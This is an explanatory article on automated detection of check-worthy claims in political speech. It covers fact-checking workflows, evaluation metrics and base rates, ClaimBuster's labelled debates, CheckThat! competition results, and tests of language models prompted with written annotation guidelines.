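# Automated detection of check-worthy claims in political speech

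## What check-worthiness detection does in fact-checking

Political fact-checkers compare what politicians say in public with the available evidence and publish the result. Check-worthiness detection uses software early in this work to pick out the statements in speeches, debates, interviews and news reports that most deserve a fact-checker's time.

Independent fact-checking groups first appeared in the United States in the early 2000s and spread to other countries in the following decade. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects in 116 countries for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, which has tracked the field since 2014. Most are nonprofits, though some belong to newspapers or broadcasters. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 member organisations. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, and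 87.6% of those that answered the question covered elections and political claims. The field has begun to shrink. Ryan found that more than thirty projects stopped in 2025 while ten started, and the Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost twenty years.

### From monitoring to publication

Fact-checkers start by following the morning interviews, watching parliament, reading the papers and going through tips from readers. Many find this monitoring the hardest part, according to *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), for which the British charity Full Fact interviewed fact-checking teams in six world regions. At the height of Spain's 2019 elections, the group Maldita.es was receiving a WhatsApp tip every thirty seconds. La Silla Vacía, in Colombia, closed its hotline because it could not keep up.

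Fact-checkers then have to choose which claims to check. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025), an article for the Poynter Institute, reports a survey of 70 fact-checking organisations on what they consider when choosing. Potential for specific harm was the most common factor, at 93%, followed by the size of the audience (83%) and the influence of the speaker (81%). Only 26% said they considered which political side a claim came from. The organisations largely agree on which factors matter, but interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers in *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) showed that they typically set priorities ad hoc.

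After choosing a claim, fact-checkers research it, which takes far longer. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, advises its reporters to start with any evidence the speaker can offer and then look for earlier fact-checks on the subject. The reporter traces any statistic to its source and gives the speaker a chance to reply. Colleagues edit the article, which is then published, often with a rating such as "false" or "half true". Some organisations then ask the speaker for a correction and watch for repeats of the claim.

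Computer scientists have built tools for nearly all of these steps. The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) describes a pipeline of software that extracts claims, ranks them by priority, retrieves evidence, predicts a verdict and generates an explanation. A separate branch searches for claims that someone has already checked. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the latest round of an annual competition in which research teams build systems for shared tasks, added a task on writing the full fact-checking article. Check-worthiness detection comes early in the process, between monitoring and the editor's choice of claims, and has done so since ClaimBuster, a 2017 system trained on labelled debates.

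It is unclear how many newsrooms use software to choose which claims to check. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work, but the questionnaire had no separate entry for this step.

### One speech, sorted by hand

The tasks in that pipeline are easy to confuse, so here is a short speech by a fictional opposition leader, with its sentences sorted by hand. The last column shows made-up check-worthiness scores from 0 to 1, like those a system uses to rank sentences.

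| | Sentence | Kind | Check-worthy? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Thank you all for coming tonight." | Small talk | No | 0.02 |
| 2 | "I grew up two streets from this hall." | Factual claim | No | 0.45 |
| 3 | "Since this government took office, the hospital waiting list has doubled." | Factual claim | Yes | 0.91 |
| 4 | "That is a disgrace." | Opinion | No | 0.12 |
| 5 | "Their tax plan will cost the average family £900 a year." | Prediction | No, arguably | 0.84 |
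| 6 | "One police station in three has closed since 2015." | Factual claim | Yes | 0.80 |
| 7 | "How much longer must we put up with it?" | Question | No | 0.06 |
| 8 | "Elect me and I will build 100,000 homes a year." | Promise | No | 0.40 |

*Claim detection* produces the "Kind" column. It identifies factual claims, whether or not they are important. A factual claim is a statement that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. Here, claim detection keeps sentences 2, 3 and 6.

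*Check-worthiness scoring* adds importance as a criterion. Sentence 2 is as factual as sentence 3, and a reporter could check it with a birth certificate and a street map, but the answer matters little to the public. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual collection of labelled claims, counts a claim as check-worthy if it has implications for public policy, health, safety or welfare, if it is in dispute, or if it can sway opinion or behaviour. The same paper acknowledges that check-worthiness is a continuum and that the yes-or-no label is a convenience for annotators. Check-worthiness also changes over time, because falsehoods about current events usually matter more than old ones, as *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) notes.

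*Claim matching* looks for new repetitions of a claim that already has a fact-check. Suppose a fact-checker looked into police stations last month and found that one in five had closed, not one in three. Matching software would connect sentence 6 to that article, and ideally would do the same for "a third of our police stations are gone", so nobody would need to repeat the research. Machines already do this on a large scale. According to an EU report cited by Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, Meta used claim matching to label 27 million additional posts in six months of 2024.

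The table does not include a *verdict*, which is a judgment of whether a claim is true. To reach one for sentence 3, a reporter would have to find out which list the speaker meant and whether the figure counts patients or cases. Full Fact (2025) has seen patients and cases confused well over fifty times in claims about the British health service. The waiting list may have doubled, as the speaker said, but the sentence would still be just as worth checking. Full Fact's software finds and ranks claims for its own staff and for other newsrooms, but the organization never asks a language model whether a claim is true.

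Sentence 5 is hard to classify because it is a prediction. Full Fact's claim-labelling software treats predictions as unverifiable and discards them. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) treats prediction as one type of claim among several, and has annotators judge separately whether each claim is worth checking. An editor might prefer the second approach here, because the £900 must come from some calculation, which a reporter can check now.

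### The volume that motivates automation

A person can sort eight sentences in a minute, but Full Fact says in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) that its tools process about a third of a million on a typical weekday. That figure covers everything the tools monitor for more than forty organisations in thirty countries, so no single newsroom has to deal with all of it.

Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield write in their Poynter article that in July 2025, Full Fact's software identified an average of 240,437 pieces of content a day that Full Fact or one of a dozen other organisations could have checked. The software then removed more than 99% of them as opinions, predictions, repeated claims or matters too abstract to have much effect. That left several dozen for people to consider, and Full Fact writes at most ten full fact-checks a day.

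"More than 99%" understates the filtering. Removing exactly 99% would leave about 2,400 items, so the software has to remove 99.98% to get down to fifty. Dudfield runs Full Fact's AI work, so these are the developer's own numbers, and they measure how much the filter removes, not how many check-worthy claims it removes by mistake. Measuring that requires a set of sentences that people have already labelled and a scoring method.

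### Keeping score

*Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that deserved flagging. *Recall* is the share of deserving sentences that the system flagged. A system can buy either at the expense of the other: flag everything and recall is perfect, flag only the single most obvious claim and precision probably is. *F1* combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

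Flagging every sentence in the invented speech that scores above 0.5 selects sentences 3, 5 and 6, two of which were sorted by hand as check-worthy. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.8.

These measures need a cut-off. Other measures look only at the order. *Precision among the top k*, or P(k), is the share of the k highest-ranked sentences that are check-worthy. In the speech the order is 3, 5, 6 and then the rest, so P(1) is 1, P(2) is 1/2 and P(3) is 2/3. *Average precision* takes P(k) at each position where a check-worthy sentence turns up, adds these values, and divides by the number of check-worthy sentences there are. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) writes it as

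AvPrec = [P(1) × rel(1) + P(2) × rel(2) + … + P(n) × rel(n)] / R

where n is the number of sentences, rel(k) is 1 if the sentence at position k is check-worthy and 0 if it is not, and R is the number of check-worthy sentences. The speech gives (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. Averaging over several debates produces *mean average precision*. Real transcripts are much less kind than an eight-sentence speech: in the 2018 round of the competition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018), the best English system reached 0.18.

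If the editor decides that sentence 5 was worth checking after all, F1 and average precision both rise to 1 even though the software has not changed, because every score in this field measures agreement with somebody's labels.

### Why rare claims produce so many false alarms

The *base rate*, the share of all sentences that are check-worthy before any filtering, affects a detection system's results more than most people expect. If 1% of 300,000 sentences are check-worthy, there are 3,000 to find. A system with 90% recall that wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 2,700 check-worthy sentences and 29,700 others, so only about 8% of the flagged sentences would be check-worthy.

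- It flags 2,700 of the 3,000 check-worthy sentences.
- It also flags 29,700 of the other 297,000.
- Precision is 2,700 out of 32,400, or about 8%.

The system correctly classifies 90% of check-worthy sentences and 90% of the rest, but eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. Its F1 is 0.15. At ten seconds per flag, a person would need ninety hours to review a day's flags. To raise precision to even 50%, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to 0.9% without losing recall.

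Some common measures can be high even when a program finds no check-worthy claims. A program that flagged nothing would classify about 99% of the sentences correctly. Its weighted F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to their size, would be about 0.985.

A base rate of 1% is close to what one fact-checking organisation picks from debates. In the test debates of *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021), labelled by what the American site FactCheck.org chose to check, 46 of 4,584 sentences (1%) were check-worthy. *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020) used PolitiFact's choices and had 56 of 11,218 (0.5%). *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (2019) counted a sentence if any of nine outlets had checked it, which gave 880 of 5,415 (16%) in four debates from the 2016 American campaign. The illustrative system, unchanged, would have a precision of about 4% on the 2020 labels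 and 64% on the labels for the 2016 debates, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. The lower rates are probably underestimates, since a reporter who runs out of time leaves some check-worthy claims unchecked, so they are labelled as not check-worthy.

### Why tools rank as well as classify

An editor who can commission ten fact-checks needs a list with the best candidates at the top rather than 32,400 flags. The editor can then read down the list until time runs out. If the illustrative system also scored its sentences, and 60 of the top 100 were check-worthy, precision among those 100 would be 60%, and the editor could read them in under twenty minutes. The competition organisers also define the task as ranking. Their 2019 round required a score for each sentence so that the sentences of a debate could be put in order of priority. *A Context-Aware Approach* adds that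 most news outlets rarely check more than 50 claims per debate, so the first 50 places matter most.

Classification can still reduce the number of claims to be ranked. Full Fact reports that labelling claims by type cuts its daily volume from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. However, rankings and classifications do not convert easily into each other. *Entity-Assisted Language Models for Identifying Check-worthy Sentences* (2022) could not compute precision, recall or F1 for earlier competition entries, because those teams had submitted scores without yes-or-no labels.

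Figures for the top of a ranked list leave out the check-worthy claims ranked lower. In the example, the top 100 contains 60 of the 3,000 check-worthy claims, or 2%. Probably nobody will look at the other 2,940, so whatever determines the order strongly influences which claims get checked.

### Three views of who should choose

There are three main views on what should determine the order in which claims are checked. Many machine-learning researchers would train a model on sentences that professional fact-checkers chose in the past, then have it score new sentences by their resemblance to those. Others would write a list of questions about harm, reach or public importance and have a language model apply it to each sentence. Full Fact and many working editors want people to choose, with software filtering out greetings, opinions and repeats and suggesting where to look.

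A trained model, written criteria and an editor could each treat the £900 tax claim differently. The model would rank it high if fact-checkers had often picked similar lines before, whatever their reasons. Under written criteria, its rank would depend on the rule for forecasts, which anyone who disliked the result could read and amend. An editor might consider who produced the figure and whether the rest of the party was about to start repeating it, and might judge the same claim differently a week later.

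Each position also depends on an assumption that could be false. Learning from past choices makes sense only if those choices reflect a standard that fact-checkers share. Using written criteria assumes that a model can apply them accurately, and evenly across parties and topics. Leaving the decision to editors assumes that they will still use their own judgment when given a ranked list, rather than simply starting at the top.

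## The view that machines can learn selection from labelled debates

Fact-checkers seldom write down why they picked one sentence over another, but their published work records what they picked. Ordinary readers can also mark the sentences that matter in an old debate, even if they cannot define "matter" exactly. People who trust trained models think these labels are enough. They argue that a program given several thousand labelled sentences can find what the marked ones have in common, then score every new speech, interview and parliamentary sitting at almost no cost per sentence.

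Speed is a large part of the case for this view. Researching and writing up one claim takes a fact-checker about a day, while phrases from the news reach blogs in around two and a half hours, so any time saved in finding claims helps. A trained model also applies the same weights to every speaker, and anyone can count its errors by testing it on labelled sentences held back from training. Few newsrooms could measure an editor's judgment this way. The outlay is also modest. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (2018) put the cost of ClaimBuster, the best-known system of this kind, at roughly $150,000, and described extracting claims from text as the greatest success of research on automated fact-checking.

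Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built ClaimBuster. An early version appeared in Hassan, Li and Tremayne's *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (2015). *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) gives the full account of the data, the model and its trial run in the 2016 American election. Most later work reuses their data or reacts to it.

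### Labelling fifty years of debates

ClaimBuster is a supervised classifier, which means a program that learns to sort items from examples that people have already sorted. The quality of the sorting therefore limits everything that follows. The team collected transcripts of the 30 general-election debates that American presidential candidates held between 1960 and 2012. Out of 28,029 sentences, they concentrated on the 20,788 that came from candidates and ran to at least five words. Labellers then put each sentence in one of three classes:

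- Non-factual sentences, such as opinions and many questions. One example is "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- Unimportant factual sentences, such as "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."
- Check-worthy factual sentences, such as "He voted against the first Gulf War."

What separates the second class from the third is whether the general public would want to know if the sentence is true.

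The labellers, who could earn up to ten cents a sentence, were mostly students, professors and journalists who followed American politics. An earlier pilot on a crowdsourcing site had produced poor data. Each labeller began with 30 practice sentences, and the website showed the right answer and the reason for it after each one. About one in ten of the later sentences was a hidden test, drawn from 1,032 sentences whose labels three experts had agreed on. A matching answer lowered the labeller's total by 0.2. Confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one raised it by 2.5, and any other mistake raised it by 0.7. Labellers whose average was zero or below counted as top quality.

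These weights were fairly strict. A labeller who made only the worst kind of mistake could get about 7% of the test sentences wrong and still pass, while one who made only milder mistakes could get about 22% wrong. Of 374 labellers, 86 passed, and they supplied 52,333 of the 76,552 labels. The website stopped showing a sentence once at least two top-quality labellers had chosen the same class and that class had more than half of the top-quality labels. After about twenty months, 20,617 sentences had met this condition. Of these, 66% were non-factual, 10% were factual but unimportant, and 24% were check-worthy.

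That is over 99% of the sentences, but the figure does not measure how often labellers agreed, because the website kept collecting labels on a disputed sentence until one side had a majority. The final label does not record the dispute.

### From a sentence to a score

A classifier of this generation cannot work on raw text, so the developers first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called features. Most of ClaimBuster's 6,615 features were words, each given a weight that rose if the word was rare in the rest of the collection. Another 43 features counted parts of speech, such as past-tense verbs or cardinal numbers, and 26 counted types of named entity, such as people. The last two were the sentence's length and a score for how positive or negative it sounded. In one debate a candidate recalled that George W. Bush had inherited a budget surplus and a national debt of "a little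 over five trillion". ClaimBuster represented that sentence as 21 words, three past-tense verbs, two cardinal numbers, one person and a rather negative tone, along with the weights of its individual words.

The model that turned features into a decision was a support vector machine. If every sentence is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, this method looks for the boundary that separates the check-worthy points from the others with the widest possible gap, while tolerating some points on the wrong side. For the final score, the team grouped the non-factual and unimportant sentences together as "others". A new sentence falls on one side of the boundary or the other, at some distance from it. A second step, Platt scaling, converts that signed distance *f* into a probability:

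P(check-worthy) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

The method fits the constants A and B to labelled examples, so that points far to the check-worthy side of the boundary get probabilities near 1 and points far to the other side get probabilities near 0. This probability is the check-worthiness score. It estimates how likely ClaimBuster's labellers would have been to call the sentence check-worthy, which is not quite the same as the chance that a newsroom would check it.

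To see which features were most useful, the team trained a different model, a random forest, and measured how much each feature helped it. Past-tense verbs helped most, followed by cardinal numbers. Numbers appeared in 45% of check-worthy sentences and 6% of non-factual ones. Given the class sizes above, a sentence with a number was more than two and a half times as likely to be check-worthy as non-factual.

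Both findings make sense, since claims about the record tend to be in the past tense and statistics tend to be checkable. They also show the method's weakness, because these features all describe how a sentence is phrased, and none measures how many people a claim affects or what would follow if voters believed it. More than half of the check-worthy sentences had no number, and a claim such as "the hospital waiting list has doubled" doesn't need one. Supporters of trained models can reply that phrasing and importance go together often enough for the scores to be useful. This can be tested, at least for a given kind of text.

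### Accuracy on debates and on tweets

The team ran its main tests on the 8,231 sentences labelled at an earlier stage. They used four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the sentences and testing on the remaining quarter, in rotation. On check-worthy sentences, the support vector machine had a precision of 72% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 of about 0.70. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, was more precise (79%) but found only 46% of the check-worthy sentences. Every model did poorly on unimportant factual sentences, and the support vector machine found 24% of them.

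The part-of-speech and entity features, which took some effort to build, raised the support vector machine's F1 on check-worthy sentences only from 0.694 to 0.695. Its performance also hardly changed as the data grew from 4,000 sentences to 20,000. A few thousand labels were therefore enough, which keeps labelling costs low, but another twenty months of labelling would not have made this model much better.

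The team tested whether an existing program that sorts sentences into subjective and objective ones could find check-worthy claims by filtering out opinions. The program marked 574 of the 731 non-factual test sentences as objective, and 44 of the 238 check-worthy ones as subjective. These errors are a good reason to train on labels made for the purpose.

The model's ranking looked better than its classification. Precision was about 95% among the 100 highest-scoring sentences (Hassan and colleagues give 96% in their text and 94.3% in their table) and 68% among the top 500. But roughly one sentence in four in this collection was check-worthy. At that base rate, a model with 72% precision and 67% recall must have wrongly flagged about 8% of the sentences that were not check-worthy. If only 1% of sentences were check-worthy, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.

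The team also tested the model on 1,000 political tweets, drawn at random from 27 million and labelled by hand, of which 39 were check-worthy. Precision was 0.50 in the top 10, 0.30 in the top 50 and 0.19 in the top 100. The last figure is about five times what a random order would produce, and somebody reading those 100 tweets would have found about half of the check-worthy ones. That precision is still far below the 0.95 on debates. The rarity of check-worthy tweets accounts for some of the drop, and the change from debate language to tweets probably accounts for some more, but the test cannot separate the two effects.

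### The 2016 primaries

The 2016 campaign was a harder trial for ClaimBuster. It processed the closed captions of the debates live, scored each sentence as it arrived and posted the highest-scoring ones online. The team later compared its scores for the 21 primary debates with the claims journalists had chosen to check. CNN had published verdicts on 224 claims and PolitiFact on 118. The model had been trained on general-election debates up to 2012, and most of the primary candidates had not appeared in those, so this was a fair test of whether the pattern it had learned applies to other debates.

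The model's scores agreed to a degree with fact-checkers' choices. Sentences that CNN checked had a mean score of 0.433, compared with 0.258 for those it did not check. For PolitiFact, the means were 0.438 and 0.258. Gaps that large over so many sentences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores also differed somewhat by party and topic.

However, the claims that CNN chose to check scored 0.433 on average, below the 0.5 cut-off that the team itself used for highly check-worthy claims. The average alone does not determine how many scored below 0.5, but since no score can be negative, at least 13% must have. If the scores were spread evenly around their mean, more than half did.

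The 1,260 sentences that scored above 0.5 came to about sixty per debate, while CNN checked about eleven and PolitiFact about six. An editor who read all sixty would still have missed a fair number of the claims that CNN's journalists picked, and a lower cut-off would catch more of them only by making the list longer. Ranking the sentences without a cut-off would not solve this, because many sentences CNN passed over scored higher than many it checked.

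The model may have disagreed with CNN because it missed what makes a claim newsworthy. Or CNN, with room for eleven claims, may have passed over dozens of others that deserved checking, in which case a good model should disagree with CNN. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because ClaimBuster's labellers answered a question about public interest, while CNN's journalists were choosing what to check in one evening.

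### Learning from what fact-checkers actually checked

One response is to drop the hired labellers and train on the journalists' decisions themselves. The CheckThat! competition did this when it began in 2018 at CLEF, a European conference series that runs shared tests for search and language technology. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) describes the task, which was to mimic how one organisation, FactCheck.org, selects claims. Sentences counted as check-worthy if they made a claim that FactCheck.org had challenged, including repetitions by the same speaker, and the rest counted as not check-worthy. Entrants ranked the sentences in each debate or speech, and the highest mean average precision won.

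These labels are appealing because they record what professional fact-checkers did under real conditions. The model in *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* learned from nine outlets at once and predicted which of them would pick each sentence, while CheckThat! used labels from only one outlet.

The first results were disappointing. The best official entry in 2018 scored 0.133, against 0.049 for a random order. The organisers' baseline, which used only words and short word sequences, scored 0.120, higher than six of the seven official entries. Speeches were easier than debates, possibly because a larger share of their sentences was check-worthy.

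Later rounds changed the labels, the texts and the measure, as the table shows for English political speech. The shares are for the whole test set, including any speeches and interviews.

| Round | Source of the labels | Check-worthy share of test sentences | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FactCheck.org's choices | 3.9% | 0.133 (mean average precision) |
| 2019 | FactCheck.org's choices | 1.6% | 0.166 (mean average precision) |
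| 2020 | PolitiFact's choices | 0.6% | 0.087 (mean average precision) |
| 2021 | PolitiFact's choices, plus matches with earlier fact-checks | 5.6% | 0.402 (mean average precision) |
| 2024 | Annotators' judgements | 26% | 0.802 (F1) |

The scores in the last column mostly rise and fall with the share of check-worthy sentences in the third, so they may not show steady progress with a bad year in 2020. That year the organisers moved their main task to tweets and kept debates as a "legacy task". According to *Overview of CheckThat! 2020*, the best system for English tweets reached 0.806, nine times the best score on debates in 2020. Of the 140 test tweets, 60 were check-worthy.

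Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* that PolitiFact checks only a few claims per event, so the data contained many check-worthy sentences with the wrong label. They left the training data unchanged, but for the test debates they used a search formula to look for sentences that matched an existing fact-check, then reviewed the results by hand. Check-worthy sentences made up 1% of the training set and 5.6% of the test set. The winning score rose from 0.087 in 2020 to 0.402 in 2021, but the simple word-sequence baseline also rose, from 0.053 to 0.235, so much of the gain must have come from the new test set. In earlier rounds, systems had probably been marked wrong for ranking highly some check-worthy claims that PolitiFact had not had time to check.

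The same round included a Spanish dataset that was a compromise between the two kinds of label. Journalists at the fact-checking organisation Newtral went through tweets from the accounts of 300 Spanish politicians and labelled them specifically for the task, so a claim could no longer go unlabelled just because reporters had been too busy to check it. The best system scored 0.537 on these tweets, and the baseline scored 0.450.

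### Context, speakers and sound

Many sentences make no sense without context. One of the check-worthy examples from the 2018 data is Donald Trump's reply to Hillary Clinton about her husband's record, "Well, he approved NAFTA". A model given only those four words has no way to identify "he". (ClaimBuster's training data excluded sentences this short.) Human labellers sometimes need context too, and ClaimBuster's asked to see the preceding sentences about 14% of the time.

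Context should therefore help, but entrants tried several ways of adding it and gained little. In 2018 a team from Copenhagen combined its neural network with an earlier model that used each sentence's place in the debate. The combination scored 0.115, compared with 0.181 for the network alone, perhaps because the test speeches lacked the structure the earlier model needed. *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the next round. Copenhagen won with a network that read one sentence at a time and scored 0.166, while a version that also read the previous sentence scored 0.158. Another team's score rose from 0.088 to 0.090 when it added the speaker's identity as a feature.

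These differences are too small to prove much. The runner-up in 2019 did use the two preceding sentences, and scored 0.160. When the same team trained the same network for 1,350 rounds instead of 1,500, it scored 0.182, which would have won. The test set had only 110 check-worthy sentences, so moving a few of them up or down the list could reorder the leading teams. Copenhagen's training method produced a more convincing gain. Most entrants trained their models to label each sentence correctly. Copenhagen also penalised its network for ranking an ordinary sentence above a check-worthy one, and without that penalty its score fell to 0.150. The team also pre-trained the network on additional debates, using ClaimBuster's scores in place of human labels, so a system meant to imitate FactCheck.org still relied partly on the older labelled data.

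A transcript also loses the speaker's voice, where emphasis or hesitation might help identify check-worthy claims. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (2023) tested this by matching the 2021 transcripts to 48 hours of recordings, which produced a collection of 34,489 sentences, 748 of them check-worthy. The best of three text models scored 0.372, and the two simpler ones scored 0.239 and 0.223. The best of several models trained on sound alone scored 0.253, and training an audio model to reproduce a text model's internal representations raised that to 0.300. The best combination of the top text model with audio models scored 0.382.

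Adding sound raised the score by 0.01, and even that gain is doubtful, because the researchers tried many variants and reported the best test result for each combination. On Trump's sentences alone, an audio model did beat the best text model, by 0.343 to 0.327, which could mean that a model can learn one person's delivery. Trump spoke 278 of the 291 check-worthy sentences in the full test set, so even the figures for "multiple speakers" mostly measure how well a system picks out his check-worthy claims.

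### Fine-tuned transformers and the end of the shared task

The best text model in the audio study was BERT, one of a family of neural networks called transformers that replaced hand-built features around 2020. A transformer first learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text, for instance by predicting words that the developers have hidden. Developers then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and continuing training on the labelled sentences. The network represents each word based on the words around it, and fine-tuning adjusts those representations to the task, so nobody has to decide in advance that past-tense verbs or numbers matter. The 2021 winner on debates used BERTweet, a transformer pre-trained on some 850 million English tweets. On average, six of its ten top-ranked sentences per event were check-worthy, which makes the list usable for an editor with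 time for ten checks.

The scarcity of check-worthy sentences remained a problem for these models as well. In the audio study, BERT did best when the researchers discarded nearly all the sentences that were not check-worthy, leaving 417 of each kind for training.

The competition returned to debates in 2024 after two rounds that mainly used tweets. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) describes two changes that favour high scores. The task became a yes-or-no decision, scored by F1 on the check-worthy class. The English training data came from a later release by the ClaimBuster team, so the labels were again based on what annotators thought the public should know rather than on what PolitiFact had checked. The organisers annotated new debate sentences for the test. Of the 26 teams, the winner reached an F1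 of 0.802 with a fine-tuned open-weight model, and the runner-up reached 0.796 with an older type of transformer, also fine-tuned.

ClaimBuster's support vector machine scored about 0.70 on similar data in 2017. The two tests used different sentences, but the comparison is the closest in this history, and it suggests a moderate improvement over seven years. It is also the best evidence for learning from labels. When trained people have sorted sentences by a stated question, and about a quarter of the sentences qualify, models can reproduce most of their decisions. The evidence that models can reproduce a particular newsroom's choices is much weaker, perhaps as much because of the choices as the models. Fact-checkers' selections depend on time, staffing and the day's news, and may be inconsistent.

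The CheckThat! Lab has not run a check-worthiness task since 2024, so its latest figures for the task describe models that are now several generations old. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (2025) describes tasks that included rewriting claims in a standard form, checking numerical claims, and telling subjective sentences from objective ones, which the organisers call related to check-worthiness. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, the organisers still place check-worthiness first in the fact-checking process and write that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance, so they do not appear to regard the problem as solved.

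## The view that written criteria should decide, applied by a language model

ClaimBuster's standard for a check-worthy claim is contained in about 20,000 labels and the weights a model learned from them. The training data included the labellers' answers but not the question they were asked, so an editor who thinks the system underrates claims about housing has no rule to look up. The editor can only collect new labels and retrain the model.

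Others would write the criteria first and have a language model apply them to every sentence. Readers, rival newsrooms and politicians' press officers could then see the criteria and object to a particular line. If the newsroom accepted the objection, it could edit that line and apply the new criteria to the next speech without retraining the model. Majer and Šnajder (2024) also argue in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* that labelling is expensive and has to start again when the criteria change, and that fact-checking organisations have spent years refining principles that can be given directly to a model in a prompt.

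Some fact-checkers want this openness for their own teams. In the interviews for *Misinformation as a harm*, one asked for tools that would let everyone see the reasons behind a decision and contribute to the discussion. Another, an editor, hoped a tool could remove bias from the selection.

### From a guideline to a ranked list

Political scientists call a document that defines categories for labelling texts a codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats earlier labelling studies with language models, uses a compact layout with a rule of at most ten words for "yes", one for "no" and one for tricky cases. For the opposition leader's speech, a newsroom might write:

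- Yes: factual claim about public services, money, health, safety or rights.
- No: opinions, greetings, promises, and facts of purely private interest.
- Tricky: forecasts count if a published calculation lies behind them.

Under the third line, the £900 tax claim would count if someone had published the calculation behind it.

The newsroom puts these rules and one sentence of the speech into a prompt and asks for a yes or a no. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of "yes" can serve as the check-worthiness score:

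score = P("yes" | guideline, sentence)

Software repeats this for each sentence and sorts the sentences by score. The prompt can also include a request for a short reason, which an editor can then dispute. One fact-checker in the interviews wanted a tool that showed at a glance which claims were harmful and why. However, the model generates this reason too, and it may not explain how the score came about.

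### The first careful test

Majer and Šnajder knew of no earlier work that had put detailed worthiness criteria into prompts. They took five English datasets whose creators had published their annotation guidelines, and turned those guidelines into prompts with as little rewording as possible:

- 1,032 sentences from American presidential debates, the ones on which ClaimBuster's experts had agreed.
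- 251 tweets about COVID-19 from the 2022 CheckThat! competition, 39 of them check-worthy.
- 275 sentences from environmental articles and reports. Here the check-worthy ones suggest that a product or service is good for the environment.
- 1,622 sentences from news articles about COVID-19. Half of them make a claim on one of four set topics, and these count as check-worthy.
- 816 sentences from American governors' speeches, labelled only for whether they contain a verifiable claim.

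The researchers tested four prompts per dataset on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The bare prompt asked whether the sentence contained a check-worthy claim (or, for claim detection, a factual claim) without defining the term. The second prompt introduced the task and the labels, the third explained the labels or gave general principles, and the fourth added examples from the guidelines. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned BERT on the labelled data. The table gives F1 scores for check-worthiness, with GPT-4 Turbo first and Llama second in each cell.

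| Prompt | Debates | Tweets | Environment | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.805 / 0.743 | 0.467 / 0.439 | 0.416 / 0.290 | 0.583 / 0.586 |
| Task and labels | 0.885 / 0.655 | 0.552 / 0.415 | 0.773 / 0.755 | 0.572 / 0.502 |
| With explanations | 0.889 / 0.751 | 0.583 / 0.433 | 0.690 / 0.745 | 0.480 / 0.466 |
| With examples | 0.927 / 0.637 | 0.556 / 0.426 | 0.596 / 0.742 | 0.523 / 0.469 |
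| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.938 | 0.472 | 0.822 | different test set |

The environmental sentences offer the best evidence that a written definition can guide a model. The word "check-worthy" does not convey that the annotators were looking for green marketing, and a short definition from the European Commission raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.416 to 0.773 and Llama's from 0.290 to 0.755. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell when the next prompt told the models to reject sentences that were too technical or not specific enough, perhaps because it applied those conditions more strictly than the annotators had.

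On the debates, GPT-4 Turbo improved with every addition and came within about 0.01 of BERT. ClaimBuster's three categories are simple and have clear examples, which probably helped. This is the most impressive result for written criteria, but also the most doubtful, because the debate sentences and their labels had been public for years, and Majer and Šnajder warn that the training data for OpenAI's models may have included them. Llama also lagged on this dataset, though it kept pace with the other models elsewhere.

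The guidelines for the tweets and the news sentences were poorly suited to a yes-or-no prompt. Annotators had rated the tweets on a graded scale, so after the conversion "no" covered jokes, trivial claims, dull claims and tweets with no claim. On the tweets, the best prompt scored 0.583, against 0.698 for the best competition entry. Only 39 tweets were check-worthy, so a few different decisions could change the prompts' ranking. The news guidelines covered only the four topics, not check-worthiness. Flagging every news sentence would have scored 0.667, more than any of the prompts.

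Adding detail to the prompt hurt performance most on the governors' speeches, where GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.844 with the bare question to 0.541 with explanations. With the most detailed prompts, all three models still missed the same 65 sentences. One was "We are finally going to fix the darn roads", which the annotators had counted as a factual claim although it reads like a promise.

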